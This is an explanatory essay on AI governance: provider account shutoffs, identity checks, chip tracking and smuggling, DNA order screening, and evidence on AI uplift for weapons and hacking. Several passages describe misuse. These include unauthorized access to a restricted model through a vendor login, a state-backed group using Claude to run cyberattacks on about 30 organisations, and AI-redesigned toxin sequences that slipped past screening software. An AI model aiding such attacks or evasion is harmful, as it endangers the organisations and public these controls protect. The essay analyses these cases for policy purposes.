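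The order showed that this power is fast but not always precise. A provider can choose which accounts to close by any feature it has recorded, such as billing country. Anthropic had not recorded nationality, so it could obey only by cutting off every user. A government that wants to be able to impose a narrow restriction has to decide beforehand what providers should record about their users.

After a provider revokes access, users still have the answers they received, the programs they wrote with those answers, and any model they distilled from them.

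The ability to switch off a service abroad can drive customers away. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the June order that depending on American AI is risky. They mention the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir, which advised its customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

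Most of that rise must have come from other causes, such as price, because the order lasted less than three weeks. The launches that followed the order show that companies saw a selling point, but they aren't evidence that many customers left, since developers need months to train a model and only a day to write an advertisement. The general worry is still sound, because a hospital that builds its records system on a hosted model needs some assurance that it won't suddenly lose the model. Clear grounds for suspension, notice where the danger permits it, and a quick appeal would provide some of that assurance. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

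### The use of Mythos Preview through a vendor

An incident two months before the order tested how well a host can control who uses its model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using it without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating.

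The group kept any answers it had obtained, and Anthropic could not get them back. The incident also made the company's promise to limit the model to organisations that would use it for defence less credible. A restriction on who may use a model depends on the security of every supplier with a working login, just as a restriction on a chemical depends on the security of every subcontractor that stores it.

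But the reports described people using the model, not taking its weights, so Anthropic could still close the vendor's access, replace passwords and keys, and look through any records of what the group had asked. If the group had copied the weights, closing the vendor's access would not have stopped them from using the model.

The harm from such an intrusion depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that an intruder sends 1,000 requests a day and each answer takes up 5 kilobytes. After two weeks the intruder has

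14 × 1,000 × 5,000 bytes = 70 megabytes

of text, while a provider that notices on the first day limits the loss to 5 megabytes. A thief with a fast connection, by contrast, needs about 13 minutes to copy the weights of a one-terabyte model, and a guard who arrives in the fourteenth is too late. Hosting thus restores something that nuclear inspectors rely on, which is that finding a loss early keeps it small. Even so, one answer may be enough if it contains a working exploit for a hospital's computers.

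The benefit also depends on someone noticing the unauthorized use. Anthropic's public response was to a journalist's report, which suggests but does not prove that its own monitoring had not already caught the group. Login records from a trusted vendor look normal even when an unauthorized person is using the account. A provider can look for use at odd hours or from unfamiliar machines, and can give each vendor employee a separate login so it knows which one to close.

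### What identity checks can establish

Providers can check who their users are and where they are in several ways. A network address gives a rough location, but a user can hide it with a virtual private network, which passes traffic through a computer in another country. A payment card shows where the cardholder's bank is. A photograph of an identity document and a live picture of the user's face can together show that a particular person opened the account.

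None of these reliably shows whether someone is a foreign person under American export law. An ordinary American driving licence does not establish citizenship, since states also issue licences to foreigners, and many Americans have no passport. The law also treats permanent residents and many refugees as American for this purpose. An Iranian citizen with permanent US residence may therefore use technology that a French visitor may not. Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from some of its users in the United States to obey the June order strictly.

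When the customer is a company, the provider has to find out who owns it. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies more than half owned by firms from countries such as China, wherever the subsidiary was based. Official registers help in some countries, but owners can hide behind a chain of shell companies or a local partner who holds the shares on paper. Banks have faced the same problem for decades under anti-money-laundering rules and still open accounts for some criminals.

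A check made when an account opens does not establish who uses the account later. People lend accounts to friends, employees share logins, and criminals buy accounts that somebody else has verified. A provider can catch some of this by repeating the check.

Identity checks are more useful for enforcing a decision than for making one. If a provider closes an account for misuse, a check makes it harder for the same person to return under a new email address. It also gives the police a lead and makes distillation through thousands of false accounts more expensive. A state can issue passports for false identities and afford the extra expense, so these checks will stop hobbyists and small gangs more often than foreign intelligence services.

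### What the checks cost users

A provider that collects identity documents has to keep them safe or pass them to somebody who will. In October 2025 the chat company Discord said hackers had broken into an outside customer-service provider and might have seen the identity photographs of about 70,000 users. An AI provider's records would be more sensitive, because they could connect a name to questions about an illness, a divorce or a political protest. Some people, including those who have done nothing wrong, will stop asking such questions.

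The provider can reduce this danger by using an outside verifier that confirms one fact, such as "over 18" or "resident in Canada", without passing on the document. The verifier still has to see the document, and an investigator may later need to know whose it was, so some record usually remains.

Checks also exclude people who would do no harm. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have papers that an automated system cannot read, or a face that it fails to match. If a provider with 300 million users asks all of them for documents and wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent, it shuts out

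300,000,000 × 0.005 = 1.5 million people.

Employers also risk discrimination claims when they apply export controls to their own staff. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. Companies that applied the June order too strictly could have faced similar claims from their employees.

These burdens are easier to justify if they apply to only a few uses. A provider could leave ordinary conversation open to anyone, require proof of identity for advanced hacking tools or very high volumes of use, and investigate who owns the companies that resell access. A reseller could sign the equivalent of an end-user certificate, naming the kinds of customers it serves and promising to keep records and close accounts on request. Unlike a pump exporter, the provider could check the reseller's daily traffic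 against the certificate and cut off access the same day if the two did not match.

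## Controlling the physical inputs that information still needs

A provider can close a user's account only if it hosts the model. When somebody else has the weights, a government has to find things to control that this person still needs and cannot copy. Training and running a model both take chips. Instructions for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon are no use without materials, equipment and people who can do the work. Officials can count or withhold many of these inputs even after losing track of the information.

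### Why chips suit a control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling AI's physical inputs. It argues that very few companies can make AI chips, and that these chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data, algorithms or finished models.

Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs

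20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts = 25.5 megawatts

before cooling, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Satellites can photograph a building of that size, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses. An operator could put the chips underground or inside a factory, though Sastry and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so with an AI supercomputer. A photograph also doesn't reveal which models the machines are running.

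Anyone who wants to use a chip has to own it or rent time on it, and the owner can cut off an intruder by disconnecting the machine. Regulators can also set precise limits, because engineers can measure a chip's speed, memory and connections.

Chip production is unusually concentrated. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when the paper appeared. By comparison, each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government can therefore cover most of the chip supply by getting a few companies to keep good records.

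### Declarations and inspections

Chips can be counted one by one and have serial numbers, so a stocktake works better for them than for plutonium. If a data centre has received 10,000 chips and scrapped 300, an inspector should find 9,700, and a gap of 50 can't be a measurement error.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building such a system on existing export licences. The seller would identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record might not need a licence if they reported every resale and relocation. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declarations, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips to prevent secret resale.

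In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system that could halt large training runs worldwide. It would include an international registry of chips, checks on buyers and limits on production. They compare it to taxation, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check afterwards. They don't assume that governments are ready to agree to it.

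An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. Ansari rates 20 technical ways of monitoring or restricting chips. Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use now, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. They have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their training.

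A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across an H100, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the chip's transistors. The obstacle is time. Nobody has published a working prototype, and one estimate allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meter. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, and warns that chip production may become less concentrated before they are ready. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on counting chips, metering electricity and reading providers' records.

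### Chip smuggling

American export controls already require sellers to know where advanced chips are going, but many chips still reach China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning by Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up there. He says Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company.

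In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers with B300 chips. They called one of the nine, a senior Nvidia manager, the "central figure". *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports. The United States had already relaxed its limits on chip sales to China (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 2026), so looser rules had not ended the smuggling.

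American prosecutors have brought larger cases. In October they accused the owner of a Californian technology company of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common route in which a front company buys the hardware, the paperwork lists a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. The American suppliers sold the chips legally, so a check on the first sale would have found nothing wrong.

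Smugglers have also tried to deceive inspectors. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, alleging that the group had set up dummy servers for auditors to count while the real ones were in China. Nuclear inspectors similarly have to watch for dummy fuel assemblies.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has responded to chip smuggling by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

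Faisal's four cases add up to $974 million. If a chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server, that comes to

974,000,000 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 24,000 chips,

or about an eighth of the 200,000 in the Grok 4 example. At the same price, the $3 billion of suspected smuggling through Malaysia would be 75,000 chips. The true total is unknown, since prosecutors see only the schemes that they discover.

Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls a good deal but does not make them pointless. A smuggled chip provides only one chip's computing power, while a smuggled model can be copied a million times. The smugglers also needed warehouses, invoices and freight companies, which investigators could trace.

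### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check for illegal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip.

A location signal works by timing. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. Suppose a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a question and receives a reply, signed with a key inside the chip, within 10 milliseconds. The chip is then no farther away than

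0.010 seconds × 200,000 kilometres per second ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres,

so it can't be in China, whose nearest province is more than 1,700 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. With several such servers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. This is usually enough to identify the country.

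The method fails if the smuggler disconnects the chip from the internet. An inspector could be sent to check a chip that stops responding, but the chip may just be broken. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorisation. That would make stolen hardware less useful, but it would also give foreign customers a reason to buy chips that the US government cannot switch off.

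The industry has publicly questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America cites as its source.

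The inspection option has a simpler weakness, because a company that knows the date can borrow chips for the day. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits, and that one type of check is enough to comply. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports this reading. The bill would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

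Congress may settle the matter soon. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate banking committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want added to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Hendrycks and colleagues write that governments should treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make, and the amount someone has largely determines what they can do. The paper reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. It also argues that rivals can cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to have it.

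Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that a nuclear weapon requires special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is essentially software with uses throughout society. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They would rather learn from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies sell them.

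In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium but think they are not close enough. People smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. In their view, an "IAEA for AI" would take effort away from standards for particular uses, such as aviation or medicine.

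Hatz, who reviewed this literature, replies that critics often assume the analogy between AI and nuclear technology must supply a template. Researchers also use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify policies that would fail, and make ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires the two technologies to be very similar. As an example of a warning, the review cites the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. A chip treaty written by the countries that already have the chips could fail for the same reason.

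The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich questions a different part of the critics' case in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that nuclear technology never came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. The lack of an agreed line for AI therefore does not rule out a treaty, because diplomats can work on one, as they did for nuclear technology in the 1950s.

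### Where the likeness holds

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that AI chips are harder to detect at ports than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and that much nuclear inspection relies on radiation to identify material. A detector at a port cannot tell a crate of AI chips from one of ordinary computer parts, so officials have to depend more on paperwork, serial numbers and tips. This matters less for large data centres, which use enough power to attract attention.

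Chips also have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium. Because the uranium has so few, an inspector who finds an undeclared stock has found a serious violation, whereas an undeclared data centre may be used to recommend videos or forecast the weather. Controls on chips therefore burden many more harmless users, and an inspector needs to know more before raising an alarm.

The most serious difference is that the number of chips needed for a given ability falls over time. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kilograms for decades. At the estimated rate of one halving every eight months, a run that takes 200,000 chips today takes

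200,000 ÷ 2³ = 25,000 chips

in two years and about 3,000 in four, even if the chips themselves do not improve. A control that stops a small country from training a particular model this year may not stop it in 2030.

Both sides of the dispute draw a similar conclusion from this. Kahn and Horowitz say that export controls give a country time before others catch up. Sastry and colleagues think compute controls may influence when people get a capability, and who gets it first, more than whether they get it. The two sides disagree more about whether that time is worth the cost of a large inspection system.

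A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes material and is not used up. Sastry and colleagues make this point themselves, and it leads to the main weakness in their approach. Unlike the enriched uranium from a centrifuge plant, the weights a data centre produces can be copied, and somebody with moderate skill who obtains them can skip the training run and all the chips it required.

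### Training, large-scale use and a single copy

How much a chip control achieves after a leak depends on how many chips the new owner needs. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 has about one trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they fit on sixteen H100s in two servers, as in the earlier example. At 4 bits each, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on one server.

A patient user may not need AI chips at all. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and at 4 bits those take up 16 gigabytes. A server with ordinary processors and enough memory can read about 400 gigabytes a second, so its top speed is

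400 ÷ 16 = 25 tokens a second,

which is faster than most people read. In practice it would be slower, especially with long documents, but a control on AI chips would not affect it.

Serving many people takes more hardware. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025 its service produced 168 billion tokens using an average of 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. Its model was similar in design to Kimi K2. Each chip therefore produced

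168,000,000,000 ÷ 1,814 ≈ 93 million tokens a day.

If a million people each receive 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, the service needs

1,000,000 × 20,000 ÷ 93,000,000 ≈ 215 chips

on average, and perhaps 650 to cope with busy hours. If each person instead runs AI agents that produce 500,000 tokens a day, the numbers are 25 times higher. The table assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip and leaves out the electricity for cooling.

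| Use | Chips | Rent per hour | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, weights at 8 bits | 16 | $32 | 20 kilowatts |
| A million people chatting | 650 | $1,300 | 0.8 megawatts |
| A million people running agents | 16,000 | $32,000 | 20 megawatts |
| Training Grok 4, for seven weeks | 200,000 | $400,000 | 255 megawatts |

Chip controls are therefore most effective against training. They can also limit a business or an army that wants to run huge numbers of agents. They do little to limit a single user, and even a chat service for a million people would need fewer chips than the threshold of roughly 760 in the American rule of November 2026.

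How much a chip shortage limits misuse also depends on the kind of harm. A gang that wants to defraud millions of people or attack thousands of companies at once needs many running copies of a model, so a shortage of chips limits it. A group that wants one recipe for a poison needs only a single copy for an afternoon, so the useful physical controls are those on its later steps, such as obtaining the ingredients.

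### Materials and practised skill

A group with a recipe still has to obtain ingredients and equipment, often from suppliers who must report suspicious orders. It also needs what sociologists call tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, people cannot learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement developed over years of work with experienced colleagues. Equations and computer programs did not replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, some of this knowledge would die with the people who had it. Later designers would have to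 reinvent part of the work, even if they had the documents.

The argument has some historical support. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet copy was not ready until 1949. Britain, which had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. Los Alamos had taken little more than two years from its opening to the first test. But both later programmes spent much of their time building reactors and making plutonium, so the dates do not show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

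In an experiment in the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and experts judged the result credible. The physicists never had to make plutonium, shape it or assemble the device. For nuclear weapons, then, the material is probably a stronger barrier than the design.

Chemical and biological weapons need less industry but still take skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues use the attack to argue that a similar group with AI could do far worse. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built factory, but its sarin was impure. Its biological programme failed. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop but used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to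 have fallen ill.

That failure shows why AI advice could be dangerous. Some of the cult's mistakes needed better laboratory work to fix, but an expert could have pointed out others in a sentence, and a model helps most with those.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus without a natural sample usually has to order DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, an employee asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Major suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders to a common standard.

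Screening places a control at the point where information becomes a physical object. Scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus in 2005, and nobody can withdraw it. But a supplier can still refuse to turn it into DNA, whether the customer found the sequence in a journal or got it from a stolen model.

Screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. Screening was largely voluntary at the time. The 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise it. A customer can also split an order among suppliers that do not share information about their orders, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Governments could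 require suppliers to share warnings and manufacturers to build screening into the machines.

AI can also make screening less reliable. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI design tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern, most of them toxins, so that their sequences looked different but might work the same way. Existing screening software missed many of the altered versions. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the repaired software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been toxic.

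### How far AI has lowered the barrier

AI has overtaken most experts on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Much of the knowledge it tests is seldom written down, which makes it close to tacit knowledge. Expert virologists answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own fields correctly, and OpenAI's model o3 answered 44 per cent. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that four leading American developers disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. They think the models probably still lacked critical skills for making weapons.

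In one trial, access to AI models did not help more novices complete laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

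The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Small gains also multiply over a long project. Suppose that a project has five steps and a novice has a 30 per cent chance at each. With AI the chance rises to 42 per cent. The chance of completing all five goes from

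0.30⁵ ≈ 0.24 per cent to 0.42⁵ ≈ 1.3 per cent,

more than a fivefold increase, although failure is still by far the likeliest result. The 30 per cent is invented, and real steps are not independent.

Models have improved a great deal since the trial, and robots can now do some of the manual work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed some 36,000 reactions, which robots in Ginkgo's laboratory carried out, and had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. A novice who rents such a laboratory does not need manual skill. But the laboratory's owner can check the customer and the experiment, as a DNA supplier does, so automation also creates a new point at which controls can be applied.

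AI has therefore weakened the barrier of expertise much more than the barrier of materials. Manual skill was still a barrier in mid-2025, but it may not remain one for long. Controls on DNA, precursors and automated laboratories become more valuable as knowledge gets easier to obtain.

### Attacks that need only code

A cyberattack needs no physical input equivalent to the DNA order. The harmful product is a program or a series of commands, which a model can write, test and run. Hackers also rely on tacit skill, but they use it on a computer, where an AI agent can do the same work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group did not have to buy or ship anything that customs officers could have stopped. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

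Anthropic could at least close the accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own server, no supplier could have refused it.

Some attacks on physical equipment are harder. Building the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, required detailed knowledge of those machines, and its makers reportedly tested it on similar ones. But many power and water systems use common industrial software. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of these systems go unpatched for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker no longer exists.

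For these systems, the remaining physical controls are ones the defender can apply. A utility can disconnect a pump from the internet, fit a valve that staff have to turn by hand, or keep spare transformers, because replacing a transformer without a spare can take years.
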